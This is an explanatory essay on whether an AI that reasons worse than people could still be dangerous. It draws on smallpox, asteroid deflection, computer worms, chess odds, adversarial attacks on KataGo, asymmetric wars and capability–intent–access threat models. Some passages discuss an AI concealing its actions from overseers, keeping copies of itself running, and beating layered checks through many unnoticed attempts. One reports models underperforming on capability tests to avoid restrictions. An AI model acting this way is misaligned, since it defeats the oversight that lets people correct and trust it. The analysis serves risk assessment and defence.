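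The campaign aimed to vaccinate 80% of the population. Vaccination can stop an outbreak without reaching everyone. If each case infects R others where nobody is immune, it infects only R(1 − v) when a fraction v of people are immune. For smallpox, R was probably about 5, so at 80% immunity each case would infect an average of 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 other person. Above that level, each case leads on average to less than one new case, so the outbreak dies out. Health workers also reported cases every week, and special teams contained each outbreak. This worked better than expected because smallpox spread more slowly than described in textbooks. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

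Human reasoning eventually defeated smallpox, but that doesn't show that a threat is safe because its reasoning is inferior to ours. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, all of them after Jenner had discovered the vaccine.

People have also begun to defend themselves against asteroids. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was heading for Earth. NASA had said it would count a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as a success. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that the impact shortened the orbit from about 11.92 hours to about 11.37, a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a later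 and more precise figure of 33.24 minutes.

The spacecraft's own momentum would have changed the orbit by only about 7 minutes. The rest came from debris that flew off the surface and pushed the asteroid the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Researchers had expected the debris to help but didn't know how much. They also didn't know what had happened to the asteroid itself until the European spacecraft Hera arrived in late 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the crater extends across the asteroid's entire width, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders now surround the pair. NASA needed a test because nobody could have worked all this out by reasoning alone.

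### Warning, means and time

To protect people, reasoning needs warning of the danger, the means to stop it, and enough time to use them.

| Danger | Warning | Means | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, from 1967 | Weekly reports of cases, which a visible rash made easier to find | A heat-stable vaccine that gave lasting immunity | About ten years, at the cost of many deaths along the way |
| COVID-19, in early 2020 | A few weeks, and people could spread the virus before they felt ill | Distancing, masks and hospital care, but no vaccine | Too little to prevent a pandemic |
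| An asteroid on course for Earth | Good for the largest, poor for those that could destroy a city | One successful test of deflection | Decades if astronomers find it early, possibly none if they don't |

For asteroids, we can calculate how much difference time makes. A small push along the direction of travel eventually shifts an asteroid from where it would have been by roughly

d = 3 × Δv × t

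where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time since the push. Shifting it by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, takes a change of about 7 millimetres a second if the push comes ten years ahead, but 7 centimetres a second if it comes only one year ahead. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. A similar push to an asteroid of that size on its way to Earth would have to come about 25 years before the impact.

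Early warning is therefore essential, but it is incomplete. NASA lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, with about 50 still to find, and 11,373 wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find. A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should find most of the rest. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that funding constraints delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028, and that the search will take another 10 to 12 years. Until about 2040, many asteroids that could destroy a city may remain undiscovered. The Washington Times (2026) reports that there is currently no way to deflect one. Scientists understand the problem well, but they lack a telescope in orbit and a spacecraft ready to launch, and greater intelligence would not supply either.

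COVID-19 shows that a virus can do great harm even after people have developed vaccines against it. KFF's *Smallpox Eradication Has Lessons For Coronavirus Fight, Say Experts, WHO DG* quotes WHO's director-general, who pointed out in May 2020 that the smallpox campaign had had a vaccine and the fight against COVID-19 did not. Researchers then developed several vaccines extraordinarily fast, within a year. Yet excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, after vaccination had begun. WHO attributes the peak to more lethal variants such as Delta and to severe strain on health systems. Reasoning had produced the vaccines, but they could protect only the people who received them in time, and many poorer countries had few doses that year.

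### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster agencies, such as the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, divide risk into three parts. In its simplest form, the division is

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here hazard is the probability that a harmful event happens, exposure is the number of people it would reach, and vulnerability is the share of those people it would kill. Suppose smallpox has a 50% chance of reaching a village of 1,000 unvaccinated people this year, and would kill 30% of them if it did. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 150. If health workers vaccinate 80% of the villagers, vulnerability falls to 6% and expected deaths fall to 30, even ignoring that vaccinated people are less likely to infect others. Isolating patients reduces exposure. Eradication reduced the hazard almost to zero, though one laboratory in the United States and one in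 Russia still keep the virus.

Everyone on Earth would be exposed to an asteroid as large as the one that hit Chicxulub. People could reduce their vulnerability somewhat by storing food, but only deflection would remove the hazard. For a small asteroid, evacuating a city might be enough.

Because the three parts multiply, even a terrible hazard poses no risk if nobody is exposed to it, as when an asteroid strikes Jupiter. The hazard's ability to reason is not one of the three. We can use our own reasoning to reduce any of them, if we have the warning, means and time. An opponent who reasons could increase them, for example by finding out where we are most vulnerable, which is why people who assess threats usually ask about capability, intent and access. But a hazard that cannot reason can still be very dangerous.

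### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of the inference can object that viruses and asteroids are not agents, and that nobody meant the rule to cover such things. Perhaps the rule should be that no *agent* that reasons worse than we do can seriously endanger us. Narrowing the rule this way is reasonable, but it gives up the general version, and the narrower rule needs its own support. It can't rest on the idea that poor reasoning makes things safe, because things that don't reason at all can be deadly. It also can't cover accidents, which poor reasoning makes more likely, so it applies at most to harm an agent causes by pursuing its aims.

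Viruses and asteroids also don't react to being studied. Observing Dimorphos did not alter its course, so NASA could plan the collision years ahead. Viruses do change in response to what people do, since a new vaccine favours variants that escape it, but they can't anticipate the vaccine. An AI system could in principle react to its overseers, conceal what it is doing, or look for gaps in a defence. This makes the comparison less exact, but it hardly supports the inference that inferior reasoning would make AI safe, because a threat that reacts is usually harder to stop than one that doesn't. People do have some advantage over an agent that reasons badly, because they can deceive, deter or bargain with it, which they can't do with an asteroid.

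The most serious difference is physical. Software lacks a virus's ability to copy itself using our cells and an asteroid's enormous energy. Yampolskiy's list of objections to AI risk includes a version of this point, that AI has no body and so cannot hurt us. A program on a disconnected computer can do very little, but most computers are connected to others, and many control machinery or hold information that people depend on.

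### Programs that copy themselves

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual rough estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of those on the internet at the time. Universities and research centres disconnected from the network while staff worked out how to remove it. The worm had no aims and could not hold a conversation or solve a puzzle.

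NotPetya did far more damage in June 2017. It made data on infected computers permanently unreadable, first in Ukraine and within hours around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, which denied responsibility. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and lorries queued outside its ports because nobody could tell which containers were where. The drug company Merck borrowed vaccine from an American government stockpile because it could not produce enough. Workers at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

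The division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability fits these cases well. Many machines ran the same software with the same flaws, much like a population with no immunity, and fast connections exposed them all at once. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline, leaving one copy of some essential records undamaged.

Humans did the reasoning behind these worms, which makes NotPetya a case of misuse. But its makers could not steer it once it was loose, and it also hit companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft. Morris's worm was an accident, and it did much more damage than he seems to have intended. Neither program could reason, yet both kept spreading while thousands of people tried to stop them.

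Neither worm is known to have killed anyone directly, and neither caused the kind of serious danger the conclusion is about. They show that software can do damage on several continents without a body or intelligence. Showing that it could kill millions of people would take a further argument, probably about software that controls something physical, such as weapons, power stations or a water supply.

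### The need for a mechanism

Viruses and asteroids can kill people without reasoning, but that doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since houseplants don't reason either and are harmless. Even if AI reasons badly, we can infer little from that about whether it is dangerous.

We know that smallpox was dangerous because we know how it spread and what it did to the body. We can calculate the damage an asteroid would do from its mass and speed. Anyone who claims that an AI system is seriously dangerous likewise has to explain what it can do, what it is connected to, and how that could lead to very many deaths or to people losing control. Those who claim it is safe have to show where that explanation fails. The system's poor reasoning may be part of their answer, for example if the harm would require a long and secret plan, but they have to show that it does require one.

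## Agents that reason worse and still win

Viruses and asteroids can kill millions of people without reasoning at all. People who think inferior reasoning would make AI safe can still argue that no *agent* that reasons worse than we do can beat us, because an agent has to get past opponents who are trying to stop it. Games and wars are good tests of this narrower claim because both sides want to win and there is usually a record of who did.

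### Ratings and upsets

Chess players use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. At a gap of 200 points this is 24%, and at 400 points it is about 9%. At 800 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and the world champion, it is about 1%.

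A much weaker player therefore hardly ever wins a game, and is even less likely to win a long match. Suppose the gap is 200 points and, for simplicity, there are no draws. The weaker player wins 24% of single games but has only a 3% chance of winning most of the games in a match of 11. She has a 95% chance of winning at least one of them.

A champion can lose one game and still be champion. But if the weaker side needs only one win to do irreparable damage, the stronger side's greater ability gives it little protection over 11 games, because the weaker side has a 95% chance of winning at least one.

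### Chess with missing pieces

Some of the best evidence that the better reasoner wins comes from chess games in which the better player starts with fewer pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a post by the developers of the free chess program Leela Chess Zero, reports that Leela beats grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games after giving up a rook, usually valued at five pawns. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Leela can start without its queen, usually valued at nine pawns, and a person needs nearly the strength of an international master (the title below grandmaster) to break even.

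In another blitz challenge, Leela started without its queen, while its human opponent started without only a knight. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster, spending only one or two seconds on most moves. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best move matters much less in such games than keeping the position tense. Leela even sacrifices more pawns to give its opponent chances to go wrong.

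These results support the idea that better reasoning can make up for a large disadvantage in resources. But the machine was the better reasoner here, so the results are reassuring about AI only if people do in fact reason better than AI.

A better reasoner can also lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage. In three official matches, another leading program, Komodo Dragon, played grandmasters without one of its knights. Marcogio9 (2024), writing for the Leela project, reports that it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 overall, the best result by any program in official matches of that kind up to then. According to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one, presumably because it allows more checking for traps. A machine that reasoned worse than people would likewise have a better chance against them if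 it had plenty of time and a large advantage in something else, such as money or weapons.

### Plans with many steps

Taking control of anything important would require a long series of actions. If a plan has n steps, each step works with probability r, and any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability rⁿ. A 100-step plan has a 37% chance of success if each step works 99% of the time, but only about a one in 38,000 chance if each works 90% of the time. A slightly less reliable agent therefore does far worse at long plans, which is a good argument for inferring that AI would be safe if it reasoned worse than humans.

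Yann LeCun uses the same formula to argue that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each fragment has a chance e of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers, an answer of n fragments is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. On a slide quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, he called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but the formula depends on doubtful assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

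The ability to recover from errors makes the most difference. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps but, once off course, has a 10% chance of correcting itself at each step. In the long run it is on course about 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of still being on course after 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption. They cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of fragments depend on distant parts of the text, and argue that the rest are easy to get right. If 90 out of 1,000 fragments are critical in this way and each has a 1% chance of error, the model gets all 90 right about 40% of the time. But if the critical share stays the same as the text gets longer, the chance of getting them all right still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The fall is slower than exponential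 only if the number of critical fragments grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis but have not measured it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named the words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they answered directly, even the best made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. LeCun's formula overestimated these models' accuracy because one error made the next more likely.

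Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. In a version of the task in which a model had to carry out many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without such reasoning, whereas R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the formula rewards small improvements. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing

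ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Developers can also add checks from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER, which solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves. It splits the task into single steps and repeatedly asks a model for each step until one answer leads by a set number of votes. It also discards answers whose form suggests a mistake. With a required lead of four votes, a wrong answer would win about once in 100 million steps if each vote is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and only one wrong answer is possible. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER as an example of how splitting up a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors from accumulating. This works well for a puzzle with a known method, but it would help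 less when nobody can say what the next step should be.

Compounding error is therefore a poor reason to think that language models cannot produce long pieces of correct work, since a programmer can go back and correct a bug. It is a better reason to doubt that a machine could carry out a long secret plan. The third assumption, that errors are unrecoverable, fits secret plans quite well if somebody is watching and acts on what they see, because the machine cannot make that person forget it.

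### Many attempts

An agent that usually fails may succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p, and N attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 95%. This is the compounding-error formula applied to the defenders, who have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt but only a 5% chance of stopping all 300. The IRA made the same point in a statement after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

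We can combine this with the time horizons that METR measures. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon h as the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

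where t is the length of the task in human working time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If an agent has a 12-hour horizon, and its chance of success halves with every 12 hours a task would take a person, it completes a 60-hour task with probability 1/32, or about 3%. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes, so it would be hopeless at a 60-hour job that had to work first time. But if somebody starts 100 independent runs of that job, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The agent would therefore be quite dangerous at a job where somebody could run it that many times and discard the failures.

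Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which fitted METR's data with

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

and found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents, where a constant rate would mean k = 1. The 60-hour task would then succeed 16% of the time, and 17 independent runs would be enough for a 95% chance of success. Hamilton's estimate for people was about 0.37, which would give them a 28% chance at the same task if they had the same horizon. This is some evidence that people hold up better than machines on long tasks. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, found that the failure rate increases as a task goes on, and that performance can collapse within 16 steps.

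METR's curve combines easy and hard tasks of the same length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can look the same whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during each task. The declining failure rate that Hamilton found may therefore come from differences between tasks.

These differences also make the results of repeated runs correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's repeated runs of each model on each task. Zhao reports their finding that in 83% of cases the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again. Suppose half of all 60-hour tasks are beyond the agent, and it succeeds at the others about 6% of the time. Its average is still 3%, but its chance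 of completing a given task within 100 runs is only about 50%, and further runs hardly help. Shared blind spots would limit Karnofsky's copies in the same way.

The calculation also assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and with probability q it fails in a way that lets the defenders put an end to all further attempts. However many attempts the agent plans, its chance of ever succeeding is

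p / (p + q)

With p = 1% and q = 10%, that is 9%, compared with 95% for 300 attempts that nobody notices.

Defenders can also learn without catching the attacker. If the chance that an attack succeeds starts at 1%, and each failure teaches defenders enough to reduce it by a twentieth, the total chance of success over repeated attempts never exceeds about 18%. The IRA never killed Thatcher. Its Brighton bomb had taken weeks to prepare, and security was much tighter after the attack.

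### The Go program that loses to amateurs

An attacker is much better off if it can make its mistakes in private. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones.

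Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes and trained the attacker again. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. Examining only 600 positions per move, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against KataGo examining 4,096, enough to make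 KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million, the attacker won 72% of games.

The attackers are bad at Go. Human amateurs beat the attackers, the attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock, paper, scissors. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they give each player a single number. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

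KataGo's developer tried to correct the weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won up to 92% of games. They then spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the updated KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

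| KataGo's defence | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Rule against early passes | First ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | New attack that does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
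| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost fewer than half its games to the last attacker when it looked far enough ahead, and new attackers needed much more computing power to beat it at that level. But it still did not learn how to handle rings in general. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the different rings about equally easy to deal with, whereas each new variation could beat KataGo again.

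So, at least in a game, an agent that is worse overall can reliably beat one that is far better. Researchers designed the attacker's training and chose its target, which makes the experiment more like misuse than like a machine acting for itself. But they did not have to understand Go better than KataGo or find the weakness themselves, because the attacker found it by trial and error during training.

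The experiment also depended on unusually good conditions for the attacker. KataGo stayed the same throughout, and the attacker could play against it any number of times and lose without consequences. A person who had lost two games to the same trick would start to look out for it, and nobody can copy a human guard to practise against. The nearest equivalent would be a system that tries different messages on millions of people and keeps the ones that work, which could find weaknesses that most people share.

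The same results offer limited comfort to anyone who expects machines to surpass us. People may find similar blind spots in a superhuman AI, but they would need a copy to practise on, and an AI that could change its behaviour after a defeat would be a harder target than KataGo.

### Wars won by the weaker side

In the real world, wars are the most obvious contests in which the weaker side sometimes wins. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied conflicts in which one side was far more powerful than the other, by roughly ten to one in armed forces and population. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a reading note on his work, reproduces his count:

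| Period | Conflicts | Share won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Over the two centuries, the weaker side won about 29% of these wars, even though its opponent had an advantage of ten to one. In the second half of the twentieth century, the stronger side won no more than about half of them.

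Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy can make power irrelevant. He begins with the 1974 boxing match between George Foreman and Muhammad Ali. Foreman hit much harder, but he wore himself out punching Ali, who was leaning back on the ropes, and Ali knocked him out in the eighth round. In war, an army can attack the enemy's forces directly, or it can avoid them and wear down the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do. According to a summary of his book by Harvard's Belfer Center, the strong tend to win when both sides use the same kind of approach, and the weak do better when the approaches differ.

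The weaker sides in such wars had fewer soldiers and less equipment, but there is no reason to think that they reasoned worse. The wars therefore do not prove that an inferior AI could defeat us, although people sometimes cite them as proof. If strategy overcame superior power, the wars are evidence for the importance of reasoning. They count against a different argument for safety, which is that AI is harmless because it has no army.

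The count also leaves out weak countries that gave in without fighting because they saw no hope, so it may make resistance look more promising than it usually is. Many of the winners only had to outlast an enemy that could go home. The United States left Vietnam because what Americans stood to gain no longer justified the losses. People defending themselves against an AI that threatened their survival would have nowhere to retreat to, and would presumably fight much harder.

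The wars do show that the two sides may need quite different things to win. A government fighting guerrillas has to control the country, while the guerrillas only have to avoid destruction until the government gives up. A machine would face the harder task if it had to govern a hostile population, and a much easier one if it only had to keep copies of itself running somewhere, though surviving that way would not put it in control.

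### What the weaker agent needs

An agent that reasons worse has its best chance when one success is enough, failures do it little harm and go unnoticed, and its attempts vary enough that they don't all fail for the same reason. It also helps if the defender has a weakness that lasts long enough to be found and used. Searching for holes in widely used software nearly meets all these conditions, because an attacker can practise on a copy and a single hole may give access to thousands of machines. Taking over a government in secret meets almost none of them, because it requires many successes in a row against people who change their behaviour when they become suspicious.

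The size of the gap still matters, because it determines p. If an agent has a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance, it needs about 3 billion. Some tasks are so far beyond a poor reasoner that p is practically zero, and no feasible number of attempts will help. But p depends on the gap at the specific task. KataGo's attacker was far worse than KataGo at Go as a whole, but better at exploiting one weakness in KataGo's play.

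Defenders can change several of these conditions without reasoning any better. They can limit the number of attempts, investigate failed ones, and use more than one check. If one check lets through 1% of attempts, an attacker with 300 tries has a 95% chance of getting past it. If every attempt also has to pass a second, independent check that lets through 1%, the chance falls to 3%. But the second check only helps if it catches attempts that the first one misses. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so using one to check the other's decisions could leave the attacker's chance much closer to 95% than to 3%.

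## Capability, intent and access

The program that beat KataGo was bad at Go overall, and anyone who knew only that would have expected it to lose. But it was very good at exploiting one weakness, it had been trained to beat KataGo, and it could play against KataGo any number of times. We can judge other dangers by the same kinds of factors: a system's capability at the task that would cause the harm, its intent (the purpose that steers it), and its access (what it can reach).

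None of these questions requires ranking minds. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any ranking on a single scale would be arbitrary. Capability always concerns a particular task, so we can find out whether a program can break into a bank's computers without deciding how intelligent it is.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed, in an article on disarmament, that

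perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the two factors multiply, an unarmed country seems harmless however hostile it is, and a heavily armed friend seems harmless too. The political scientist Alexander Wendt later remarked that Americans feel less threatened by 500 British nuclear weapons than by five North Korean ones. Singer wanted to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union found it so hard to disarm. Each side took the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent, so a new missile raised both factors.

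Singer's formula describes how threatened a government feels, and a government can feel safe when it is not. Intent is usually harder to estimate than capability. Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, also analyses threats in terms of the harm an opponent can do and the perceived probability that he will do it. He thought people generally find it easier to judge what would count as harm than whether the opponent will carry out the threat.

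Detectives ask about means and motive, which correspond to Singer's two factors, and also about opportunity, which corresponds to access. Someone who was in Vienna at the time of a stabbing in Leeds had no opportunity to commit it, whatever his motive. In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson used changes in opportunity to explain why burglary in the United States had risen so much since 1960. More homes stood empty during the day because more women went out to work, and televisions and other valuables had become lighter. These changes could increase burglary even if nobody had become more inclined to steal.

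Capability, intent and access together make a harm possible, but not necessarily likely. A cook has the means and the opportunity to poison her family every evening, and perhaps a motive after a bad quarrel, but this rarely happens. Textbooks on computer security teach that an attacker needs a method, an opportunity and a motive, and that removing any one of them prevents the attack. This is true of attacks, but accidents can happen without a motive.

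### How researchers apply it to AI

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers test separately what a model can do and what it tends to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to make weapons, and planning over long periods. A harmful purpose can come from a user (misuse) or from training that leads the model to pursue something its developers or users did not intend (misalignment).

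Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, assuming it were misused or misaligned. Military planners often reason this way, preparing for what an enemy could do because they cannot be sure what it intends. The rule makes sense for AI because tests of intent are unreliable when a model knows it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now regularly recognise tests. In some experiments, models also scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing both capability and intent but describes the science of doing so as nascent.

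Shevlane and colleagues add that a model doesn't need to have every capability itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply what is missing. A model that would fail at most steps of a plan might therefore still complete it if it can do the one step its user can't. But intent achieves little without capability. They note that even terrorist groups with plenty of money and determination often fail to cause extreme harm.

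They say less about access, though they note that releasing a model greatly increases its exposure to the outside world. Lee Sharkey and seven colleagues gave access more attention in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), where they discuss a system's "affordances". The psychologist James Gibson coined this word for the opportunities that an environment offers a creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that these opportunities depend on the creature's own capabilities and intentions. A staircase lets an adult reach the next floor but is an obstacle to a baby. Similarly, a command line is useful only to a system that can write commands.

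An AI system's affordances are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it for affecting the world. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its current affordances from what it could do after using them to get more. For example, an agent that cannot run a large calculation on its own computer could use a web browser and a company credit card to rent a bigger one. An evaluator who considered only the agent's own computer would underestimate what the agent can do.

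The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named two requirements for loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, and they must use them to undermine control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third, an environment that gives the system the opportunity to cause harm. It divides this into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI can affect things) and permissions (what it may do through them). For example, an electricity grid is critical, but an AI connected to it can do much less damage if it may only read the meters than if it may switch off power lines.

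*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on an AI's surroundings rather than its capabilities. Experts don't agree on which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, or how much of each, so it is hard to write rules about them. But a company can withhold the payroll system's password from its software assistant without first settling how well the assistant reasons.

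### Six cases compared

The table applies the three factors to six cases. Access here means everything the thing could affect, with or without permission.

| Case | Reasoning | Capability | Intent | Access | Serious danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox before its eradication | None | Infects people and copies itself | None | Everyone without immunity | Yes |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid on course for Earth | None | Enough energy to cause a mass extinction | None | The whole planet | Yes |
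| Foolish leader with nuclear launch codes | Human, but poor | Little of his own, but weapons and crews supply it | The leader's | A nuclear arsenal | Yes |
| Chess program on a disconnected computer | Superhuman, but only at chess | None that could hurt anyone | To win the game | One screen | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Uneven | Explains, writes and persuades | From its training and its users | Everyone who reads its answers | Only if people act on its answers |
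| Agent with passwords to accounts | As uneven as the chatbot's | The same, and it can operate software | From its training and its users | Whatever the accounts control | Depends on the accounts |

The quality of reasoning does not determine danger, since smallpox is deadly without reasoning at all and a chess program that reasons well is harmless. These cases are easy because everybody already knows the answers, so the last two rows of the table are a fairer test. The chatbot and the agent may run the same model. Their reasoning is then identical, but most people would rightly be more careful about the agent. The agent might have the password to a shared calendar or to the controls of a chemical plant, and which one it has greatly changes the danger without changing how well it reasons.

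A chatbot without tools is less isolated than the chess program, because it gains a kind of access to the world whenever people do what it suggests. Someone may follow its bad medical advice, for example, or use its instructions to make a weapon.

Capability still matters. A language model from 2019 could not have carried out a plan against the chemical plant even with the password, because it could barely stay on one subject for a page. But it might have caused an accident if someone had let it issue commands.

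### Harm without intent

Singer's multiplication gives the wrong answer for smallpox. A virus has no intent, so the product is zero. This doesn't count against Singer, who was writing about governments, but a model of danger from AI has to include accidents. One way to do this is to separate the two routes to harm. For a system with a given amount of access,

P(harm) = q × s + (1 − q) × e

Here q is the probability that a harmful purpose steers the system, s is the probability that the system then succeeds, and e is the probability that it causes the harm by accident. For a virus, q = 0, but e can be very high.

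Suppose an agent helps to run an electricity grid. To take some invented figures, there is a 0.1% chance this year that it pursues a harmful aim, and it would succeed half the time. There is also a 1% chance that it causes a disastrous blackout by mistake. The total is

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.05%

Removing every harmful purpose would remove only about a twentieth of the risk.

Poor reasoning reduces s but increases e, so its net effect on safety depends on which part of the formula is larger. Both are close to zero for a system that only answers questions about poetry. For a system that controls a power grid, e may be much more important than s.

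Limiting the agent's access lowers both s and e. If it can read the grid's meters but cannot switch anything off, it can neither attack the grid directly nor black it out by mistake. It could still mislead the human operators with false reports, so neither s nor e falls to zero.

### Machines without motives

John Searle used the argument of his Chinese room to dismiss the danger from superintelligent machines. In October 2014 he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". They will therefore not rise up and kill us "all by themselves". Searle's argument goes roughly like this:

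1. To set out to destroy us on its own initiative, a machine would need beliefs, desires and motives.
2. Only a conscious mind has these.
3. Running a program does not make a machine conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy us on its own initiative.

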